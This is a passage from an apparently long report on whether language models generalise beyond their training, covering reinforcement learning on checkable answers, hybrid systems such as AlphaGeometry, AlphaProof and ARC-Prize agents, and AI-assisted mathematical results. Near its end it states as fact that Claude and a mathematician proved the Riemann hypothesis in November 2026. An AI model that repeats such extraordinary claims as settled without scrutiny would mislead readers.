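| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning clearly generalised better than supervised fine-tuning here, but its gains in the card game were small. The fine-tuned model's fall to 1.3 per cent in navigation may be largely because it kept using the old type of direction. Reinforcement learning also worked only after some supervised fine-tuning had made the model's output consistent enough. The starting model could already do both tasks to some extent, so these results show only that training improved an existing general skill.

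Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, asked which kinds of novelty such training reaches. They trained Qwen models on problems from fixed templates and tested them in three ways:

- **Exploratory:** a harder version of the same problem, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on an octagon.
- **Compositional:** a problem that combines separate skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials after practising common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials.
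- **Transformative:** a problem that needs a different strategy from the one that worked in training.

For the third kind, a training problem might be to count the five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. A model can solve this by going through the possible cases. The test problem is to count the words of length n that one can make from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Here it is easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use one letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3. For n = 5, the answer is 240.

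Reinforcement learning clearly helped with the exploratory problems, though less as they became harder. It helped only a little with combinations, which fits the results on chains of functions, since the models were trained on the skills separately. It hardly helped at all when the problem needed a new strategy. This is striking because counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a textbook method that was probably in their pretraining data. Training on one method may have made the models less likely to use another. But the models were small, and the results date from June 2025.

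### The edge of a model's ability

These findings look contradictory partly because nobody knows exactly what most base models have learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems.

A program generated a graph of quantities that depended on each other, then turned it into a story, for example about animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. The researchers could therefore change a problem's mathematics, including its length, independently of its setting. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which excludes most lucky guesses.

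The base model trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 tries, it could solve nearly all problems of this length and some with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges.

On the familiar problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems the model trained on. This is the sharpening that Yue and colleagues described. But models that trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved at pass@128 on harder problems, both those of that length and those with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard had little of this effect. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 per cent.

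Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. This would explain much of the disagreement between studies. Yue and colleagues tested standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that found new abilities mostly used artificial tasks with little or no coverage in pretraining.

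The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is the most important result, because the base model almost never solved them and the training data didn't include any. Improvement in the middle range could be called sharpening, since the base model could already solve some of those problems. Each round of training rewards only what the model can already sometimes do, but as the model improves, it begins to solve harder problems occasionally. Repeated sharpening could therefore lead to abilities that the original model didn't have in any practical sense. The researchers recommend retesting the model as it learns and moving on to harder problems.

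A second experiment tested how much a model needs to know about a new setting for reinforcement learning to help there. During pretraining, the model saw one kind of story in problems of every length, but a second kind only in problems with two operations. When these two-operation problems made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the data, reinforcement learning on both kinds of story didn't improve the model's results on the second kind. When they made up 1 per cent, it did, even on problems with 20 operations. The correct solutions to the longer problems also had structures less like those from the first kind of story, which suggests that the model wasn't only copying familiar solutions into a new setting.

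Adding a mid-training stage before reinforcement learning also helped. In this stage, the model continued ordinary next-token training on problems at the edge of its ability. For the same amount of computation, the combination did 10.8 per cent better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 on such problems by a further 4 to 5 per cent and made the model less likely to reach right answers through invalid reasoning.

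The experiment is convincing about cause and effect because the researchers controlled all the data. But its models were tiny, and the problems all required more of the same few operations. On this report's scale of novelty, those problems were new combinations of known parts. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can produce a new concept.

### Four per cent of the tokens

It is harder to say what changes when a model gets better at real mathematics problems, which are less tidy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by letting a trained model make a few of its base model's choices. They used 120 AIME problems and Qwen3-4B, whose pass@1 rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent with RLVR.

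At each point in an answer, the researchers compared the base model's most probable next token with the trained model's. They used the trained model's token if the two differed and otherwise let the base model continue. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4 per cent, an increase equal to about nine-tenths of the trained model's full gain.

A few tokens can have such a large effect because everything that follows depends on them. In one answer, the base model added 404 and 405 to get 809. The trained model inserted "Wait", and the base model then considered whether it had counted some cases twice. Answers with tokens from the trained model were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

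Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 per cent, which was about a third of the improvement from RLVR. The later tokens contributed more. Zhang, Lu and colleagues couldn't reproduce the later tokens' effect with simple rules, such as inserting "Wait" at certain points, which lowered the score to 4.5 per cent. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and only a few were signals to stop and check. RLVR seems to have taught the model something about which choice to make at a particular point, not just a habit of stopping to check.

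Wang and colleagues had recovered almost all of the gain with an opening alone, but they used different models, allowed answers almost four times as long and trained on easier problems. Karan and Du's power-sampling method also did worse in the new tests, recovering only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain from RLVR on MATH-500 and giving no consistent improvement on AIME. Making a model's most probable solutions more frequent evidently does not fully replace training, at least on hard problems and with this limit on answer length.

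The results for many tries are more surprising:

| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model had caught up with the trained model by 256 tries, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. But the combination solved more problems than the trained model. The trained model had apparently learned useful choices but also become less varied, and both changes affected its pass@256. A low pass@k after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model learned nothing useful.

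This result doesn't prove that RLVR created solutions that the base model could never have found. The combination's lead over the base model at 256 tries could be due to chance, and more tries might have closed it. The combination also runs both models at every step, so it uses more compute per try than the base model alone.

### One success in a thousand tries

The interpretation of these results depends on whether a very rare success counts as an ability. If any chance above zero is enough, RLVR can hardly ever create a new ability, because a language model gives nearly every text some small probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, but they consider their tests meaningful because the base models succeeded within a realistic number of tries.

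But even with a realistic number of tries, models with very different abilities can have similar pass rates. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time. It will complete the solution with probability 0.7²⁰, or about once in 1,250 tries. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 97 per cent, it will succeed more than half the time. The model already had the necessary concepts, and training made it reliable enough to use them together. A model with none of these concepts could have about the same pass@1,000 as the first model had before training, by guessing a number between 0 and 999.

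The number of tries a model needs is therefore not enough to show whether it has an ability. It helps to read the successful solutions, as Yue and colleagues did, and to check whether the same method works when the numbers change. A model that occasionally finds a valid method and can apply it to new versions of the problem has learned something general, even if it is too unreliable to be useful.

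In everyday use, though, having an ability implies some reliability. We wouldn't say a pianist can play a piece if only one performance in a thousand comes out right. A rare success is useful to someone who can easily check every answer, but not to a student or a doctor who asks a question only once. Calling a change from one success in a thousand to one in two "only sharpening" therefore understates it. RLVR can give a model an ability in the practical sense even when pretraining supplied all the concepts.

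### Small open models and frontier ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from models with 100 million to 32 billion parameters. Researchers use models of this size because they can train them repeatedly and compare the results with the base versions. Companies rarely release the base versions of their frontier models, and outsiders can't repeat the training. So nobody outside these companies can say how much of a recent result, such as the perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, is due to reinforcement learning.

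Small studies may understate what reinforcement learning can do, because many of them stop early. Du and colleagues tracked features that mostly concerned format, and found that about 86 per cent of the growth in them happened within the first 50 steps. When they continued training for 2,000 steps, the share of answers that were correct in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. A short experiment could easily detect the change in format and miss the slower improvement in reasoning. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would produce models that overtake the base model, and suggested that letting models act and get feedback over many turns might help them do so.

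Frontier models could also gain less from reinforcement learning, because their pretraining covers more and leaves less room for improvement on ordinary mathematics and programming. If the reasoning of Zhang, Neubig and Yue is right, reinforcement learning should mostly sharpen existing abilities on such tasks, and add new ones mainly on problems that are hard even for the best models. Companies could test this by giving a frontier model and its base version thousands of tries at the same newly written problems, and publishing which problems each one solved.

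## Systems that combine language models with symbolic programs

A hybrid system runs a symbolic program while it answers, either to carry out steps that the language model does unreliably or to catch the model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, by contrast, needs a checking program only during training. Hybrids have achieved some of the strongest results in mathematics and on puzzles, and a few experiments show how much the language model contributes to these results.

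### Rules and variables

*The Algebraic Mind* (2001), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, makes a classic argument for symbols. A rule such as y = x contains a variable, so it works for any value of x, including values nobody has tried. A system that learns from statistics becomes less reliable as its inputs differ more from its training examples.

Marcus showed this with simple neural networks that learned to copy binary numbers. He trained them only on even numbers, which end in 0. After examples such as 1010 → 1010, people who are asked about 1111 usually answer 1111, but the networks answered 1110. The usual training method changes each connection by

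Δw = η · δ · x

where x is the activity of the input, δ is the error signal at the other end of the connection and η is a small constant. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so x was 0 and the connections from that input never changed. More even numbers would not have helped.

Today's models can do this task because a Transformer can copy any token from its prompt to its output, which is part of what a variable does. But the general worry still applies to tasks like long addition, where models made more mistakes as the numbers grew and a Python interpreter did not.

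In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger summarise the debate by describing symbolic AI as rigorous but inflexible, and neural networks as flexible but lacking rigour. A calculator, for example, can't solve a word problem about eggs until someone turns it into a sum. Many researchers have therefore wanted to combine the two approaches.

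### Ways to divide the work

In some hybrids, the model proposes answers and a program checks them. This works well when an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is right. The model can guess because a wrong proposal only wastes time.

In other systems, the model translates a problem for a solver. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) gives the example of LLM+P. Its language model turns a description of a starting situation and a goal into a formal planning problem, and a conventional planner works out the steps. People supply the list of possible actions and their effects. The planner can only solve the problem it receives, so it can't correct a bad translation. Similarly, if a model mistranslates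 the question about Oliver's kiwis as 44 + 58 + 88 − 5, a calculator will return 185.

A model can also write and run its own programs, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did for long sums. This is the most flexible arrangement because nobody has to choose a solver beforehand. However, the model still has to find the right rule, since an interpreter will also run a program that encodes a wrong one.

### AlphaGeometry's missing points

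Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, is a good example because its developers measured what each part contributed. It combines a small language model with a deduction engine, a program that applies a fixed list of geometric rules and some algebra to derive everything it can from a diagram. Many competition problems require adding new points to the diagram, which the engine can't do.

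Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The system works as follows:

1. The engine derives what it can from AB = AC and gets stuck.
2. The language model proposes a new point, D, halfway between B and C.
3. The engine now knows that BD = DC. Since AB = AC and both halves share the side AD, triangles ABD and ACD have three equal sides, so their angles at B and C are equal.

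If the engine were still stuck, the model would propose another point, and the two would continue until they found a proof or reached a limit.

The model learned to add useful points to diagrams without any human proofs. The researchers generated random diagrams, had the engine derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the parts of the diagram its proof needed. Whenever a proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used such points.

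Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO):

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine without algebra | 7 |
| Full engine | 14 |
| Full engine with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with human-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

More than half of AlphaGeometry's successes therefore needed no language model. The trained model added 11 problems, while GPT-4, a far larger model, added one. The training theorems were random, so the model had no published solutions to memorise, and what it learned about useful points must have carried over from random diagrams to competition problems. The system still solved 21 problems when the researchers cut the number of candidates it kept at each stage from 512 to 8, so it didn't depend entirely on a huge number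 of guesses.

Later work suggests that the language model wasn't essential. In 2025, a program called HAGeo solved 28 of the same 30 problems without a neural network, using a fast engine and hand-written rules for adding points. Its developers found that the engine could match a typical silver medallist even with points added at random. This shows that a fast enough search can replace much of what AlphaGeometry's model had learned. Still, the model easily beat hand-written rules when both used the same engine, which suggests it had learned something.

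### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

Geometry is unusual in that a small set of rules can produce much of a proof. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, works on other areas of mathematics using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A neural network proposes steps, a search program explores the most promising ones, and Lean rejects any that are invalid.

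To train AlphaProof, a language model translated about a million maths problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from its successes by reinforcement learning. Bad translations did less damage in this training than they would with a solver, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

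When a problem was too hard, AlphaProof trained on many variants of it. One problem from the 2024 IMO asks for every real number α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. An easier variant might allow only whole numbers. The sum is then αn(n + 1)/2, which is a multiple of n for every n exactly when α is even. This turns out to be the answer to the full problem too, although proving that takes more work.

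AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a geometry problem, which brought the combined score to silver medal level. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants have nine hours in total.

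Training on variants makes it harder to separate imitation from generalisation. The final proof may closely resemble solutions that AlphaProof had trained on shortly before, but AlphaProof found those solutions itself, and Lean confirmed that they were correct.

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to problems where some answers are better than others. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. Language models propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new version, then bases further changes on the better ones.

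AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice brings the 4 × 4 case down to 7² = 49. AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimisation program and improved the code until the program found the method with 48.

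AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying matrices that uses fewer multiplications than earlier methods. Nobody had published this method, so the system can't have copied it. Removing either the evolutionary search or the larger language model made the results worse, which suggests that both mattered. People also made an important contribution by choosing the problem and deciding that methods with fewer multiplications should score higher.

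### The ARC Prize in 2026

People designed the checker or engine in each of these systems for one field. On the ARC puzzles, researchers can instead use each puzzle's examples as the checker. Chollet and colleagues describe programs that generate many candidate rules, test them on the example grids and revise them until they fit. In late 2025, an outside team used a similar loop to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent without changing the model, although the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

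The annual ARC Prize competition requires systems that run offline on limited hardware, which excludes the leading commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the latest round, announced on 4 December, scored 91.25 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Four teams passed 85 per cent. The previous year's winner scored 24.03 per cent. In a separate contest on the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best team scored 72.56 per cent.

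*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the highest-ranked entries, a hybrid built on a general model. Frieder started with an open 176-billion-parameter Qwen model and compressed it to fit the contest's computers. To solve the puzzles, several copies of the model separately write and test programs that turn the first grid into the second. Another step then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This is useful because, as with plus and quus, several programs can fit the same few examples but give different answers for the next grid.

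For the games, each agent tries short sequences of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It doesn't change the model's parameters during a game, so anything it learns about that game has to be in its files or prompt. Frieder's best entries scored 87.22 on the puzzles and 75.56 on the games on the public leaderboards. Teams could see these leaderboards during the contest, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the final private results. Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices, some involving reinforcement learning.

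Some of what these systems do doesn't require a language model. Case and Danger's program, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It searches for a short program that reproduces the examples in a puzzle, on the principle that a good rule compresses the data. For instance, "reflect the grid" is much shorter than a list of every cell's colour. AlexNot narrows the search with pattern-matchers for the "core knowledge" that the puzzles assume.

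AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and cost about $0.000035 a puzzle. Case and Danger then combined it with the winning neural system from 2025, which had scored 24.03 per cent, and the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard. They conclude that the combination beats either part alone. That is plausible, but the three scores come from different sets of puzzles, so subtracting them doesn't show how much each part added. AlexNot's success is partly due to its designers, who chose the concepts it starts with.

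A network can solve some ARC tasks without writing a program. Chollet and colleagues report that one with only 7 million parameters scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by repeatedly revising its own answer. Some of the benefit that people attribute to symbolic programs may therefore come from testing and revising an answer, which a network can also learn to do.

### Are explicit rules worth the trouble?

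The ARC-AGI-3 games are a better test because an agent can plan with a program that simulates the game, without using up moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as code, test the code against what had happened so far and run it to plan their moves. They reported 99 per cent on the public games with two Claude models, though they reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* added three agents that build or test explicit rules, with scores between 99 and 100 per cent on these games.

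*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports a score of 85.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness that gives it Python, a memory and a short set of instructions. The model scored only 13.3 per cent on the same games in the standard harness, but OpenAI's two memory settings alone had raised that to 38.3 per cent. Comparing a bare model with a complete hybrid therefore can't show how much the symbolic part contributes.

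Rodionov tried to separate the effects of an agent's parts by comparing four versions of it on the 25 public games. The simplest version had to keep a written description of the game's rules. The second also had to maintain the rules as a program. The third had regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth also had to check that its program reproduced every recorded screen exactly. The table shows their percentage scores on the benchmark's efficiency measure.

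| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Program | With simplification | With simplification and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Merely requiring a program helped in only one of four cases. Checking helped, but the version with checking used about two to three times as many resources as the simplest version and also had ready-made templates and tools. A stronger model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than the agent's design. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the version with only a written description completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0 per cent, compared with 98.8 per cent for the version with checking.

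All the agents could run Python whenever they liked, so this result suggests that a strong model can decide for itself when a program would help, not that code is useless. Each agent played each game only once, so small differences may be due to chance. In an abandoned run, one agent spent 1,008 moves on a level that typically takes people 61, which shows that a model can keep a wrong theory even when it has tools to test it.

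A program that reproduces every recorded screen can also be wrong about a situation that hasn't come up yet. Similarly, an agent may do well on the public games but badly on new ones, because its designers could study the public games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) calls the private games the decisive test of whether an agent's tools suit the games in general. Frieder's score is encouraging because the leaderboard games were hidden and the agent had to write its own rules for each one.

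### Astra's shorthand

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the hidden games without a code interpreter. ARC Prize found that it had invented a compact shorthand for its notes. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to the parts coloured 8 and 10. Other notes matched operations to the coordinates of the buttons that performed them, or recorded the player's position and direction, and whether it was carrying anything. Other models had done something similar, but Astra's notes were unusually precise.

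In a separate test, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another to predict where the guards would go. A fourth program compared those predictions with what happened. For some games, it produced small software libraries.

Marcus considered this a vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often facing hostility, and that an OpenAI product now clearly made and used them. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and said nobody knew the answer. He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

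One could also conclude almost the opposite, that symbols are useful but engineers don't have to design them in. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody built a symbolic component into Astra. It may have learned to write such notes because its training data included a lot of algebra and computer code, and because reinforcement learning rewarded whatever led to right answers.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Marcus's early work argued that minds need operations over variables, but accepted that a neural network might carry them out. If a network learned these operations, that would support his view of what intelligence needs but weaken the practical case for building them by hand. The shorthand alone doesn't show that Astra has learned them, because a model can write x without treating it as a variable.

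Astra's official games are better evidence than its maze test that the model can generalise, even though its programs look more impressive. When Astra ran its maze program, the Python interpreter applied the rules exactly. In the official games, no program could execute a line like "extend8 to3", so the network had to interpret its own notes and apply the rule itself.

### Finding the part that generalises

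A checker makes a system more reliable, but it usually can't suggest an answer. Lean, for example, will accept any valid proof but doesn't indicate which one to try. Checking can still let a system succeed when its model is nearly always wrong. If each proposal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, at least one of 5,000 independent proposals will be right 99.3 per cent of the time. This works like pass@k, except that the program picks out the right answer, so the user sees only the success. A hybrid's score is therefore hard to interpret unless its developers also report the number of attempts.

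Marcus (2026) made a similar complaint in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, when OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results in October 2026. He objected that the company hadn't disclosed the failure rate, or whether the model wrote complete proofs for Lean to check or revised them repeatedly. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that wouldn't work outside mathematics. The undisclosed details matter for deciding what the model learned, but they don't affect whether the proofs are valid.

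Replacing one part of a system at a time is more informative than looking at its total score. In AlphaGeometry, keeping the symbolic engine and changing the source of new points showed that the model had learned something about geometry that GPT-4 could not supply. Results from Rodionov's agents also suggest that the model contributes, since stronger models did better with every agent design. In AlexNot, any generalisation has to come from the search and the concepts its designers chose.

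The language model and the symbolic program also differ in how many fields they can work in. AlphaGeometry's engine doesn't help with number theory, and AlphaEvolve can't start until someone has written a scoring function. A model that has learned to form a guess, test it and keep precise notes could in principle do so in a field with no program to check its work, but it would have to notice its own mistakes.

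## New results in mathematics and science

An open problem is one that nobody is known to have solved, so a model's training data shouldn't contain the solution. Testing a model on open problems gives much the same assurance as the Einstein test, but researchers can use today's best models because they don't have to keep later discoveries out of the training data.

An apparently new result doesn't guarantee that a model went beyond its training data, because the solution may already be in the literature, unnoticed. According to *AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture*, OpenAI claimed a breakthrough on one of Paul Erdős's problems in 2025 that turned out to rest on existing work. A model can also build a new proof entirely from published methods. Judging how far a result goes beyond the training data therefore requires knowing which of its parts were already published.

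### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five.

For large n, Erdős used a square grid. A point well inside a grid has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives four times as many pairs. Larger grids allow better choices than 65, but the number of partners per point still grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

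In May 2026, an internal model at OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture by finding arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart, for a fixed ε above zero. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Their version gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough because the conjecture ruled out every fixed value above zero.

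The model generalised Erdős's grid. Each grid point can represent a number a + bi, where i² = −1, and number theorists know many larger number systems of this kind. The whole numbers of a larger system form a grid in more dimensions. The model projected part of such a grid onto the plane while keeping many of its steps exactly one unit long.

This works because the number of points and the number of unit steps both grow exponentially with the dimension. Suppose d dimensions give n = 10^(100d) points, each with 10^d partners. Each point then has n^0.01 partners, so there are about n^1.01 / 2 pairs, however large d becomes.

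Much of this was already known. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of suitable number systems, and coding theorists have used such towers for decades. The method for finding many unit steps resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007. The new step was to let the dimension grow in a problem about the plane while keeping the region of the grid the same size.

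Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people had missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one number system and take larger and larger regions of it. Every system then gives the same bound as the original grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited dimension. He had thought of letting the dimension increase, but found the idea daunting.

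On the scale of novelty used here, the disproof is a new combination of known parts. It could also count as a known rule under changed conditions, since it keeps Erdős's construction and changes which quantity grows. It doesn't seem to need a new concept. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

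Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. An expert without a hint of k bits could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so the measure would be something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hint. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number systems of increasing dimension. Gowers guesses the full list would be fairly short. He thinks the 2015 proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a related Erdős problem would need a much longer list, because it used several surprising ideas. He calls this wild speculation, but the measure is a useful way to compare new combinations.

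Even the hint to look for a counterexample was valuable, because most experts believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. According to Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, it spent most of its effort looking for counterexamples. If it had simply followed the opinions in its training data, it would have looked for a proof. It tried a vast range of ideas quickly and became methodical when it reached the one that worked. This partly answers Melanie Mitchell's question about how many wrong paths the model took and how it recognised the right one.

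People chose the problem, but the model produced the mathematics in one go. A human then worked with an OpenAI coding tool to improve the presentation, and Alon and colleagues made the argument simpler and more general. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same group could have found a counterexample in about the time it spent studying the model's, but she adds that nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a group without the model's proof. If she's right, people already had the knowledge needed to find the result, though no one person had combined it in 80 years.

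### The Jacobian conjecture

Gowers was relieved that OpenAI's model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because one can imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is a good case for testing whether a counterexample can be found that way.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2), and subtracting y² from the first number undoes it. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the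 whole map.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came from work with the model Claude Fable. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this with ordinary arithmetic. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

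The mathematician Terence Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would have found this map (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*). For maps of this size, the determinant could contain about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. The map's three polynomials have at most 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total, so choosing coefficients at random would almost never make all the terms cancel.

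Tao then explains the map in a way that needs fewer miracles. It comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), for instance, is the product of

- t − 1 and t² − 5t + 6
- t − 2 and t² − 4t + 3
- t − 3 and t² − 3t + 2.

Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, so one can't undo the multiplication in general. But if one changes the first pair very slightly, the new cubic has a root close to 1. That root must belong to the linear factor, so one can recover the pair. The multiplication can thus be undone locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

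The remaining difficulty is that these pairs form a five-dimensional space, while the conjecture is about ordinary coordinates. Tao restricts the pairs to a three-dimensional part of that space. For one choice of restriction, this part is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He can verify the equivalence by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

Each step in this explanation uses familiar algebra, which suggests that the result is another new combination of known parts. But mathematicians worked out the explanation after seeing the answer, and Claude may have found the map differently. Tao's argument counts much more against a blind search than against a search among maps with some special structure. If Claude did search among such maps, choosing the structure would have been most of the discovery.

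People also had a part in it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. A couple of days later, a blogger asked Claude about the conjecture, and it replied that no counterexample had been found (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). This is a small sign that the answer wasn't already in Claude's training data, although the blogger may have used a different version of Claude.

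### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It is a statement about the zeta function, which for large enough s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers and look for the values of s that make it zero. Apart from some well-understood cases, each zero adds a wave to the distribution of the primes up to x, and the size of the wave grows like x^β, where β is the real part of the zero. The hypothesis is that β is always ½ for these waves, so when x becomes 100 times larger, each wave becomes 10 times larger. With β = 0.6, a wave would become about 16 times larger, and the primes would be distributed less regularly.

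Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Within a day, Lean's users had confirmed with several independent checkers that the proof is valid and that it proves the right statement (Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

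1. A long argument in number theory shows that certain weighted sums over primes stay below a limit only slightly larger than √x. The limit holds throughout stretches of numbers that start as late as one likes.
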